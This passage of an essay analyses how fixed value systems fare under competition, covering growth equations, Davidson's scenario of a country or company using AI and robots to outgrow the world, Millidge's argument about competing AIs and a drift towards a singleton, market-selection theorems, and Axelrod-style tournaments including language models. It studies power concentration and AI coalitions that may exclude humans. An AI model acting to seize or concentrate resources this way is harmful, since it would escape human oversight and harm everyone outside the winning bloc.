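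They also add one exponential type, whose free strands don't pair up. If it can survive in the mix, it accounts for all later growth in the total, even if it copies itself more slowly than the other types. The others keep the same amounts but hold an ever smaller share, and chance losses could then eliminate them. Sub-exponential growth therefore does little to protect a mix of value systems unless all of them grow that way.

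Chance matters in small populations even when no type grows exponentially. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, simulated ten types of strand in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. Nearly all the types survived when the population was large and copying rates were similar. In a second version of the model, cutting the supply of building blocks restored survival of the fittest.

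### When a head start beats a better growth constant

With $p$ above 1, the solution reaches infinity at a finite time,

$$T=\frac{1}{(p-1)\,k\,n_0^{p-1}}.$$

Since $kn_0^{p-1}$ is the starting growth rate, a type with $p=2$ that now grows at 3 per cent a year would reach infinity in about 33 years. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators*, give the $p=2$ formula for molecules that need two existing copies to make a third.

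Suppose one group has 60 per cent of the world's resources and initially grows at 3 per cent a year, while the other has 40 per cent and a $k$ that is 20 per cent higher. If growth were exponential, the second group would eventually take over. With $p=2$, the second group starts out growing at only 2.4 per cent a year because it is smaller, and it has only quintupled by the time the first group reaches infinity. It would need a $k$ more than 50 per cent higher to take over. With $p=1.1$, a $k$ 5 per cent higher would be enough.

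No real group can grow to infinite size, so the equation must stop holding before $T$. It can still hold long enough to give the larger group an overwhelming lead.

| | Growth rate as a type gets larger | Long-run outcome | Effect of the starting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p<1$ | Falls | Types coexist in a fixed ratio | None, if every type is present |
| $p=1$ | Stays the same | The fastest type takes over | They change the date |
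| $p>1$ | Rises | One type leaves the rest behind | They can decide the winner |

### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson applies the $p=2$ equation to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. It could if AI and robots were able to do all the work that people do, and the new workers would produce still more output. Davidson thinks growth would then get faster and faster, though he notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

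If the leading country's economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's and both follow the same growth path, then at 3 per cent growth the leader is about 14 years ahead. The lead stays at 14 years, but once output doubles every two years, that is enough time for seven doublings. Davidson calculates that the leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces over 99 per cent of their combined output.

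Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, tried to grow on its own, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to 72 per cent of world output.

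No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines output falling to a third everywhere, which would still leave the leader with its majority. He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects AI companies to sell their services abroad and most of the new machines to be built there. He tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks preventing copying would be easier than it sounds, because once AIs do the research, no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit.

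Coordination would be easier for a single company. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double that every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. Davidson considers this unlikely but plausible.

Countries and companies contain people with many different goals, so when one country or company wins, a single value system hasn't taken over. If everyone in a winning bloc grows at the same rate, the values within it keep the same proportions to one another while all values outside the bloc lose share. A value system could gain share this way just by being common in the winning country, even if it did nothing for growth.

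The bloc might not stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent the later splits, because smaller factions would have no comparable cause to unite them. If so, agreement on values would itself be an advantage, since a bloc of people with incompatible goals would be more likely to break up.

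### When the other types matter

So far, each type's growth has depended on its own size. Under *frequency dependence*, growth depends on the shares of the types around it, so a strategy can do well when rare and badly when common.

The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces to John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals want the same prize, worth 2. Hawks fight for it, and the loser suffers an injury worth $-4$. Doves share with other doves and give way to hawks. A hawk that meets another hawk has an even chance of winning, so it gets $(2-4)/2=-1$ on average.

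| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction $x$ of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, hawks average $2-3x$ and doves $1-x$. Treating these payoffs as growth rates, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(1-2x).$$

Hawks gain share when they make up less than half the population and lose it when they make up more, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves. The average payoff is 1 in a population of only doves and 0.5 in the stable mix. Selection can therefore lower average growth, which Fisher's theorem rules out when growth rates are constant.

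Microbes can show the same effect without fighting. *Tradeoffs between microbial growth phases lead to frequency-dependent and non-transitive selection* (Manhart, Adkar and Shakhnovich, 2016) models strains sharing a limited food supply. One strain starts growing early and uses food efficiently, while the other starts late, grows faster and wastes food. The food runs out quickly when the wasteful strain is common, which favours the early starter. It lasts longer when the efficient strain is common, which gives the faster grower time to catch up. Each strain's share therefore grows when it is rare, so both survive.

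Frequency dependence can also favor whichever type is already common. In the same model, an early, slow grower that wastes food and a late, fast grower that uses it efficiently each do better when common, so whichever starts above a threshold share takes over. A newcomer that could dominate the population once established may die out because its starting share is too small.

With three types there may be no resting point. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win add 1 to a type's growth rate and a loss subtract 1. Rock's share then changes at the rate

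$$\frac{dx_R}{dt}=x_R(x_S-x_P),$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. Rock gains while scissors are more common than paper, its success makes paper more common, and paper's success then makes scissors more common. The product of the three shares never changes, so in the equations none of them can reach zero and the cycle goes on forever.

In a finite population, the cycling among three types eventually ends because random fluctuations eliminate two of them, as Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey show in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2006). *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports that the average time this takes is proportional to population size, so it could be extremely long for billions of independent agents and fairly short for a few dozen powerful blocs.

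*Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008) finds that when types in a rock-paper-scissors cycle beat each other at different rates, the one with the weakest attack is almost always the survivor in large populations. If rock is bad at beating scissors, for example, scissors stay common and keep paper rare. This protects rock, because only paper beats it.

### Diversity of what?

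In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used frequency dependence to argue that competition among AIs need not destroy everything except the drive to grow. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. He explains this partly by diminishing returns to any one ability, and adds that energy used for one trait isn't available for another and that every species creates openings for others. When one species does very well, others also evolve to counter it, which he compares to people forming a coalition against anyone who seems likely to take over.

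Some of this depends on mutation. The ocean is diverse partly because new species have replaced extinct ones, which can't happen when copying is perfect. Agents with fixed goals could still learn new strategies, so a dominant group might well face new countermeasures. But these would add to the variety of strategies without adding any new values.

In the hawk-dove game, suppose that everyone who values art plays dove and everyone who values conquest plays hawk. Each group then ends up with half the population, and frequency dependence protects both. Now suppose that members of either group can play either strategy. A population in which 99 per cent value conquest and 1 per cent value art is just as stable, provided half the population plays hawk. Every agent gets an average payoff of 0.5, so the share that values art has no tendency to return to half.

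Capable agents seem more likely to be in the second situation, since almost any long-term goal gives them reason to gather resources in the same way. Christiano found this reassuring in *Why might the future be good?*, because selection then doesn't favour one long-term goal over another. It also means that a value system gains no advantage from being rare.

Coalitions against the leader protect better because they respond to a group's power rather than its style of play. But they only prevent one group from dominating, and don't guarantee a place for a small group that contributes little to the coalition.

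Millidge also makes a stronger claim, that competition tends to produce values like ours. In his view, kindness and fairness evolved because cooperation is beneficial, and anger because it leads us to punish cheats. He expects competition to have this effect only if agents have roughly equal power, remember each other's behaviour, can gain from trade, and find it impractical to calculate the best moment to betray each other. He lists ways in which AIs might not meet these conditions, such as merging or having goals so narrow that there is little to trade. He also thinks that over time the world may drift towards a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and that it would be very hard to leave that state.

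A commenter objected that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop once it no longer does, whereas friendship means caring about someone for their own sake. Others doubted that the coalitions would include humans. Millidge largely agreed, replying that cooperation might be common but "doesn't have to involve humans". His argument gives some reason to expect a varied population of AIs, but very little reason to expect it to include any particular value system.

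### When growth runs out

A limit on total growth protects slow growers more directly. Suppose the fast type grows at rate $r$ and the slow type at $(1-c)r$, so $c$ is the fraction by which the slow type lags. If growth stops when the fast type has multiplied by $G=e^{rt}$, the slow type has multiplied by $G^{1-c}$, and the ratio between them has shifted by

$$\frac{G}{G^{1-c}}=G^c.$$

Manhart and colleagues derive essentially the same rule for microbes that grow until their food runs out. Under this rule, the outcome depends on how many doublings are available and how large the difference in growth rates is relative to the rates themselves, not on the number of years.

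Even at a limit as large as $G=10^{40}$, or about 133 doublings, a 1 per cent lag in the slow type shifts the ratio between the two types by a factor of only 2.5. Two groups that started equal would finish with about 72 and 28 per cent of the total. If the slow type lags by 10 per cent, the factor is 10,000.

| Fast type's starting share | Final share, slow type lags by 1% | Lags by 10% | Lags by 25% |
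|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.5 in a million | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 in a billion | 0.001% | 91% |

With unlimited growth, the fast type would win in every cell. With a limit, starting shares matter, and a type that begins with a billionth of the world's resources finishes with half only if its rivals' growth rates are more than 22 per cent lower. On a planet where resources can grow only a millionfold, the gap must be much larger. Value systems that reduce their holders' growth rate by 1 per cent are fairly safe in either case, if holdings are secure when growth ends.

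If groups can take resources from each other, selection continues even when the total stays the same, because one group can grow while another shrinks. Suppose the group with 72 per cent of the resources has an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point a year at taking them from the other. Its share reaches 99.9 per cent after about 6,000 years.

Ordinary wear and replacement could have the same effect as theft. In the microbe model, the experimenter dilutes the population whenever the food runs out, then adds fresh food so the microbes can grow again. If each cycle allows hundredfold growth, a 1 per cent advantage in growth rate raises the ratio of faster to slower growers by less than 5 per cent per cycle, but by a factor of 100 over a hundred cycles. Owners of machines that wear out would have similar repeated chances to gain or lose share, unless each had a secure claim to the materials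 for replacements.

The type that grew fastest may not win this later contest. For microbes with a trade-off between starting early and growing fast, plentiful food favours fast growth and scarce food favours an early start. A group that expanded quickly by putting no resources into defence could likewise lose everything once it had no room left to expand.

Davidson's country faces a version of this problem. Once it reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing, and others can catch up by copying what it knows. He thinks it could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while still ahead, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. That works only if the others can't take those resources later.

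## Economic models of savers and investors with fixed preferences

In economists' models of saving and investment over the very long run, agents live forever and never change their preferences. Wealth moves between them because they save different amounts and make different bets. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, see a good analogy with natural selection but find nothing in a market that corresponds to genetic inheritance. Agents in the models have no successors, so the transmission term of the Price equation is zero.

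### The patient end up owning the capital

Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. Satisfaction a century from now counts for 37 per cent as much as the same satisfaction today if the discount factor is 0.99, and 13 per cent as much if it is 0.98.

In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differed in patience would split into the thrifty, who would own everything, and the rest, who would live at subsistence level. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version in which households earn wages but can't borrow against them. The most patient household ends up with all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

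A household with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps its savings constant when the interest rate is about 1.01 per cent. At any higher rate it saves more, which adds capital and pushes the rate back down. A household with a discount factor of 0.98 would need a rate of about 2.04 per cent to keep its savings constant. The rate doesn't stay that high in the long run, so this household spends its savings until none are left.

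The timing is easiest to work out if households can also borrow and have *logarithmic utility*, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such a household spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, equal to one minus its discount factor, whatever the interest rate. (Wealth here includes the value of future wages.)

Suppose two households start equally rich. The patient one spends 1 per cent of its wealth a year and the impatient one spends 2 per cent, so at first the patient household consumes half as much. Both earn the same return $R$, so their wealth multiplies by $0.99R$ and $0.98R$. The ratio between them, in consumption as well as wealth, doubles every

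$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(0.99/0.98)}\approx 68\text{ years}.$$

The patient household catches up in consumption after 68 years. About 450 years after that, it consumes 99 times as much as the other.

The arithmetic is nearly the same as for two groups growing at 3 and 2 per cent, except that the impatient household's consumption can fall along with its share. If total resources are fixed, its consumption eventually falls by about 1 per cent a year towards zero, because it has sold its future wages to pay for earlier spending. If the economy grows at 2 per cent, its consumption rises by about 1 per cent a year while its share shrinks.

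Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* adds a stream of new households that start with nothing and that existing households don't plan for. In some cases the most patient households still own all the capital, but in others less patient households keep some of it permanently.

### The Kelly investor

Patience determines how much people save, but their wealth also depends on how they invest their savings. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and tickets that pay 1 on heads and tickets that pay 1 on tails both cost 0.5. Betting everything on heads each round gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent a round. After ten rounds, expected wealth is 6.2 times the original stake, but the chance of having any money left is 0.6 per cent.

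In 1956 John Kelly worked out the rule that maximises the long-run growth rate instead. The investor divides the money in proportion to the probabilities, putting 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails. Wealth then multiplies by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, which gives long-run growth of about 2 per cent a round. An investor with logarithmic utility chooses the same division.

In Kelly's setting a bookmaker sets the odds, whereas in a market prices depend on who has the money. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that an investor who follows Kelly's rule in a market still ends up with all the wealth, provided that no one else follows the rule and no one saves a larger fraction of their wealth. This happens because everyone pays the same price for a ticket, so prices cancel out of the ratio between two investors' wealth. Against someone who always puts 70 per cent on heads, for example,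 the Kelly investor's relative wealth doubles about every 31 rounds whatever the tickets cost.

This suggested that markets favour a particular attitude to risk. A perfectly rational investor with a different attitude could lose everything to someone following an irrational rule.

Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that almost every rash investor would fall behind, but that a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this argument holds only with infinitely many investors. If a thousand people each bet everything on their own coin landing heads in every round, the expected number with any money left after 14 rounds is less than one.

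The argument would work, though, if the thousand people pooled their winnings after every round. The pool would grow by close to 20 per cent a round, compared with 2 per cent for a lone Kelly investor. Agents that share a value system and don't mind which of them holds the money can take risks that would ruin any one of them alone, as long as the risks are independent.

### Patience minus error

The 1992 result took saving rates as given, but in 2000 Alvaro Sandroni studied investors who choose how much to save. He found that if some of them have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive among equally patient investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a large class of economies and showed that attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

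Their result needs two conditions. Markets must be *complete*, which means that people can bet on or insure against every possible event. Total resources must also be bounded, so that they neither grow without limit nor dwindle to nothing. Discount factors and beliefs then decide who survives, through a *survival index*:

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-\sum_s\rho_s\ln\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_{is}}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is investor $i$'s discount factor, $\rho_s$ is the true probability of event $s$, and $\rho_{is}$ is the probability that investor $i$ assigns to it. The sum is the relative entropy, which is also the measure of the information added by selection. Here it measures how wrong the investor's beliefs are, and it is zero if they are correct. An investor whose index is lower than another's eventually consumes almost nothing.

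People trade until no further exchange looks good to both sides. A patient investor buys future consumption from an impatient one, and an investor who expects rain buys claims to consumption on rainy days from one who expects sun. After many years, the patient investor owns claims on later dates, and the investor with more accurate beliefs owns claims on the sequences of events that tend to happen.

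When everyone has finished trading, each investor's consumption $c_i$ satisfies

$$\lambda_i\,\beta_i^t\,p_i\,u_i'(c_i)=\eta_t,$$

where $\lambda_i$ reflects starting wealth, $p_i$ is the probability that investor $i$ gave in advance to everything that has happened so far, and $u_i'(c_i)$ is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption. The right-hand side is the same for everyone. Dividing investor $i$'s equation by investor 1's gives

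$$\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_1'(c_1)}=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_i}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_i}\right)^{t}\frac{p_1}{p_i}.$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by $t$, approaches $s_1-s_i$, so if investor 1 has the higher index, the ratio grows without limit. Investor 1 can't consume more than the whole economy produces, so investor 1's marginal utility, the denominator, can't shrink to zero. Investor $i$'s marginal utility, the numerator, must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if investor $i$'s consumption approaches zero. The shape of $u_i$ affects how fast that consumption falls but can't prevent it from falling.

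The index makes patience and accuracy comparable. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility bet once a year on an event whose true probability is always 50 per cent. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and may be wrong about the probability, while the other has a discount factor of 0.98 and is right.

| Patient investor's belief | Who gains | Years for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Patient | 68 |
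| 55% | Patient | 135 |
| 57.1% | Neither, on average | – |
| 60% | Accurate | 68 |

When investors bet once a year, extra patience of 0.01 makes up for an error of about seven percentage points. If they bet daily, the same error would cost them 365 times as much a year while the benefit of patience would stay the same, so accuracy matters far more in fast markets.

Blume and Easley point out that a market of equally patient investors with logarithmic utility follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. After each event, an investor's share of wealth is multiplied by the probability the investor assigned to the event, divided by the event's price. The price is the average of all investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. This update is also the replicator equation in discrete steps, and the same upper bound applies, since in the long run the market can't do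 better than its best-informed member.

Ties are less stable than they are under constant growth. If two investors have the same index but different beliefs, the logarithm of their wealth ratio follows a random walk. In the simplest cases, each investor repeatedly gains nearly all the wealth and then loses it.

Investors in these models can also learn while their preferences stay fixed. Among Bayesian investors who will all eventually learn the truth, those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn it more slowly. Each extra quantity reduces their wealth relative to the others' by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of time, so their share of wealth can fall towards zero even if their disadvantage in learning does too.

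### Where the result fails

When markets are incomplete, an accurate investor may have no way to bet against a mistaken one. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles in value every period. One buyer knows this and the other, an optimist, thinks it triples. Given their preferences, the accurate buyer saves a quarter of wealth each period, while the optimist's mistake leads to saving three eighths. The optimist's wealth therefore grows by half every period relative to the accurate buyer's. They start with equal wealth, and by period 10 the accurate buyer holds 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth. In a similar example with enough assets to bet on every outcome, the optimist would lose.

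Growth changes the index even when markets are complete. Let $\gamma_i$ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value to investor $i$ ($\gamma=1$ is logarithmic utility, and a higher number means faster satiation). If total resources grow at rate $g$, the investor with the highest value of

$$s_i-\gamma_i\,g$$

takes over. Someone with a high $\gamma$ expects to be richer later and sees less point in giving anything up now. At 2 per cent growth, a $\gamma$ that is higher by one half cancels the whole advantage of a discount factor of 0.99 over 0.98. Economists usually call $\gamma$ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley note that the result would be the same in a world with no risk at all.

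This matters for value systems because $\gamma$ is part of what an agent wants. Selection favours goals for which the millionth unit of resources is worth nearly as much as the first when the economy is growing, and goals with steeply diminishing returns to resources when it is shrinking.

The third exception comes from relaxing a restriction in the standard models, which use one number to set both an investor's dislike of risk and willingness to shift consumption over time. *Recursive preferences* separate the two. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) finds that with these preferences, investors with less accurate beliefs can coexist with those with more accurate beliefs, or even take over, for a broad range of plausible parameter values.

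QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* separates three effects of optimism on an investor's wealth. An optimist holds more shares and earns the extra return that shares pay for their risk. The larger holding also makes the optimist's wealth more volatile, which lowers its long-run growth. Finally, an optimist may save more to take advantage of the high returns they expect. With standard preferences, the three effects always add up to a loss for the less accurate investor, but with recursive preferences they don't have to.

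Selection can favour investors who overestimate growth. For example, if annual growth typically varies by 2 percentage points around its average, risk aversion is 5, and investors are fairly willing to shift consumption over time (an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5), QuantEcon's formulas imply that an investor who overestimates average growth by 0.2 points eventually displaces one who knows the true figure. If the overestimate is 0.4 points, both survive. An investor who underestimates growth by 0.2 points eventually loses everything to the one who knows the true figure.

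### How slowly wrong investors lose

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones lose in the end, but Yan's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow".

In QuantEcon's formulas, the speed of selection depends on $\omega$, the error in an investor's growth forecast divided by the typical size of a year's surprise. With logarithmic utility, the log of the ratio between an accurate investor's wealth and a mistaken investor's wealth rises by $\omega^2/2$ a year on average. If the typical surprise is 2 points and the error is 0.2 points, $\omega$ is 0.1 and the ratio doubles about every 139 years. If the error is a full point, the ratio doubles every five and a half years. With $\gamma=5$ for both investors and an error of 0.2 points,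 the consumption ratio takes about 690 years to double.

Luck makes selection against small errors even less reliable. After 400 years with $\omega=0.1$, the log of the wealth ratio has risen by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two investors started with equal wealth, the mistaken one is still ahead with a probability of about 16 per cent. A statistician would also need about 400 years of growth data before the error reached two standard errors, so small mistakes last in markets for much the same reason that they last in research.

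Yan also finds that slight differences in preferences can let an investor take over despite beliefs that are persistently and substantially wrong. With the numbers used here, a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98 adds about 0.010 a year to the log of the wealth ratio, twice as much as the error of 0.2 points subtracts.

### Trading algorithms

Algorithms now do much of the trading in financial markets, and they can make many more bets than people. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies what happens when different learning algorithms compete. They all have the same objective, to maximise the growth of their wealth, and differ only in their methods.

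Computer scientists judge such algorithms by *regret*, the log of the wealth that the best fixed portfolio in hindsight would have earned minus the log of the algorithm's own wealth. The log of the ratio between two traders' wealth is the difference between their regrets, plus a constant set by their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

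Surviving in the market is a harder test than the usual one of having no regret. A "no-regret" algorithm has average regret per round that goes to zero, and the best of them have total regret that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Even these lose everything to a Bayesian trader that starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, because the Bayesian's expected regret never exceeds a constant. If both start with equal wealth and the gap between their regrets is $\ln T$ after $T$ rounds, the Bayesian is a million times richer after a million rounds.

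But if the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the Bayesian loses to any no-regret algorithm, even when the closest hypothesis is very nearly right. An error of one percentage point in the probabilities can reduce log wealth by as little as 0.0002 per round, in which case a competitor that knows the true probabilities doubles its relative wealth about every 3,500 rounds. That takes about 3,500 years at one round a year, or just under an hour at one round a second.

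Easley and colleagues also design a trader with a fixed goal that starts as a Bayesian and switches permanently to a no-regret algorithm if it falls too far behind.

The agents in *Economy of Minds* (2026) are language models with fixed prompts, and they bid in auctions for the right to act. Agents that bid more than their turn is worth eventually go bankrupt, while useful specialists that bid less can accumulate wealth and stay. But new agents keep entering, so selection isn't limited to the starting mix.

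### What the wealth is for

Most of these models have a single good, which people can only consume. The survival index is the same whether consumption means building cathedrals or racing yachts. If a cathedral builder and a yacht owner have the same discount factor, beliefs and $\gamma$, the ratio of their spending never changes.

That neutrality holds only if patience, accuracy and satiation are unrelated to what people want the money for. If cathedral builders are more patient on average, their share rises, although selection acts only on their patience. Agents who care about the far future might save more for this reason. A value system that requires its holders to believe something false is also at a disadvantage if the belief affects their bets and others can bet against it.

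The winners in these models eventually spend. Survival means continuing to consume, so an agent that accumulates wealth forever without spending any of it doesn't count as a survivor. The household with a discount factor of 0.99 consumes less than its neighbour for 68 years and more in every later year.

These models assume that agents live forever. A human family fits this assumption only if every generation inherits the discount factor along with the money, and one less patient heir can spend what ten generations saved. An AI that kept its goals unchanged would fit the assumption much better.

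The models also assume that everyone keeps their promises and nobody steals. With complete markets, the impatient household eventually hands over nearly all its wages, forever, to pay for past consumption. Real debtors default, and bankruptcy courts often let them. Theft could matter just as much. If thieves took 1.01 per cent of the patient household's wealth each year and left the impatient household alone, the ratio of the two households' wealth would not change.

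## Controlled experiments with types that cannot change

Economists who model saving assume that preferences never change. Experimenters can keep types fixed, or at least check that they stay fixed, and then measure how each type's share changes. But most of their types are short computer programs, lines of beans and maize, or yeast cells, which have no goals. Researchers have only recently tried language models.

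### Axelrod's thousand generations

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet many times, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier, so cooperating can earn more than defecting over the whole series.

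The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for computer programs that play the repeated game. The second had 62 entries from six countries, and he added a program that moves at random. Each of the 63 programs played all the others and a copy of itself, in games that averaged 151 moves. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It scored about 435 points a game, and the average for the field was 388.

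Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, then asked what would happen if successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones rarer. He started every program with the same share. In each generation, a program's new numbers were proportional to its current numbers multiplied by its average score against the current mix:

$$x_i'=\frac{x_iw_i}{\bar w},\qquad w_i=\sum_j x_jV_{ij},$$

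where $V_{ij}$ is the score that program $i$ gets against program $j$. This is the replicator equation in steps. The scores $V_{ij}$ come from the tournament and never change, but $w_i$ changes as the opponents do, so growth is frequency-dependent. In the first generation, Tit for Tat's share goes from 1.59 to 1.78 per cent, and the share of the last-placed program, which averaged 220 points, drops to 0.90 per cent.

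By the fifth generation, the eleven lowest-ranked programs had fallen to half their original numbers. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had begun to shrink. Tit for Tat led throughout, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

Axelrod called this analysis ecological rather than evolutionary because selection acted on a fixed set of 63 programs. In an evolutionary analysis, mutation would also have introduced new strategies.

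### The rise and fall of Harrington

Paul Harrington's program came eighth, and it was the only one in the top fifteen that would defect without provocation. It mostly played Tit for Tat, but it always defected on move 37. After that, it defected at random, more and more often, unless the other player retaliated immediately.

For about 200 generations, Harrington's share rose along with those of the leading cooperative programs. By then the programs it exploited were becoming rare. It did less well against those that remained, so its share fell, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct.

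A population of three programs behaves in much the same way. Suppose one always defects, one always cooperates and the third is Tit for Tat. They start with equal shares and play 151-move games under Axelrod's rules.

| Generation | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for Tat | Average points per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.22 |
| 2 | 35.9% | 27.0% | 37.1% | 2.12 |
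| 5 | 30.6% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 2.16 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 20.3% | 71.2% | 2.73 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 20.8% | 79.1% | 3.00 |

The defector starts with the highest score of the three, 2.34 points a move against 2.33 for Tit for Tat. If those scores were constant growth rates, it would take over. Instead, its share peaks in the second generation because its score depends on unconditional cooperators, and it drives down their share.

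The unconditional cooperators survive, with about a fifth of the population. Once the defectors have gone, everyone left cooperates on every move and gets 3 points, so selection stops. The cooperators are still defenceless, and are safe only because the list of types is closed and no new defector can arrive.

Much the same would eventually happen in Axelrod's population. Of the 62 entries, 39 were what he called nice, meaning they were never the first to defect. Two nice programs cooperate for the whole game and score 453 points each. If only nice programs are left, they all tie, and their shares stop changing, at levels that depend on how well each program did against opponents that no longer exist.

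The average score in these populations can also rise above the best score at the start. In the three-program example, it reaches 3.00, although no program began above 2.34. With constant growth rates, the average could not exceed the best initial score. When growth depends on which other types are present, perfect copying still limits the population to the original types, but their scores can rise as the mix changes.

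### How much the field mattered

Many contestants had read Axelrod's report on the first tournament, which Tit for Tat also won. Some wrote programs that would cooperate with Tit for Tat, and others tried to exploit programs that were too forgiving. The starting mix was therefore shaped by what contestants knew about the first tournament.

Axelrod tested this by recalculating the scores as if one group of opponents had been five times as influential. Tit for Tat won five of six such variants. A program that had originally come 49th won the sixth.

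In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent, so Axelrod's tournament might well have had a different winner.

They also added programs that nobody had submitted in 1980. With up to four newcomers, Tit for Tat usually still won. But in a field of 272, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries and came only 16th, and most of the programs above it had been produced by machine training. In another test, each move in the original field had a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong. Borufsen's program came tenth, and Tit for Tat finished lower.

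Whether selection favours Tit for Tat therefore depends on its rivals. It is much safer to say that a type's success depends on the starting mix, even though every program in these tournaments is fixed.

### Language models as players

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of this kind with language models among the players. Most began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs, a Gemini model from Google and a model from OpenAI. Each agent played all the others, which made 276 matches in each of five phases. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round.

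Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros divided each type's average score per move by the average across types, squared the result, and multiplied the number of agents of that type by it. They then rounded to whole agents and adjusted the total back to 24. Squaring makes selection stronger than in Axelrod's simulation.

| Chance of ending after each round | Models | Most numerous types after five phases | Gemini | OpenAI |
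|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Older | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6), Grim Trigger (5) | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | Older | Tit for Tat (3) | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | Newer | Bayesian (7) | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | Newer | No change from the start | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | Newer | Gemini (16), Suspicious Tit for Tat (8) | 16 | 0 |

(Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats a move that paid well and otherwise switches. Grim Trigger never forgives a defection. The Bayesian program guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply.)

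The most dramatic result is in the last row, where a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Most of these matches last one round, so players usually have no chance to retaliate. Gemini cooperated on 2.2 per cent of its moves in that tournament and OpenAI's model on 95.7 per cent. By the third phase the OpenAI model was extinct. The only survivors were Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens every match by defecting. These two types nearly always defect against each other and earn about 1 point a move, so selection left the population worse off than it was at the start.

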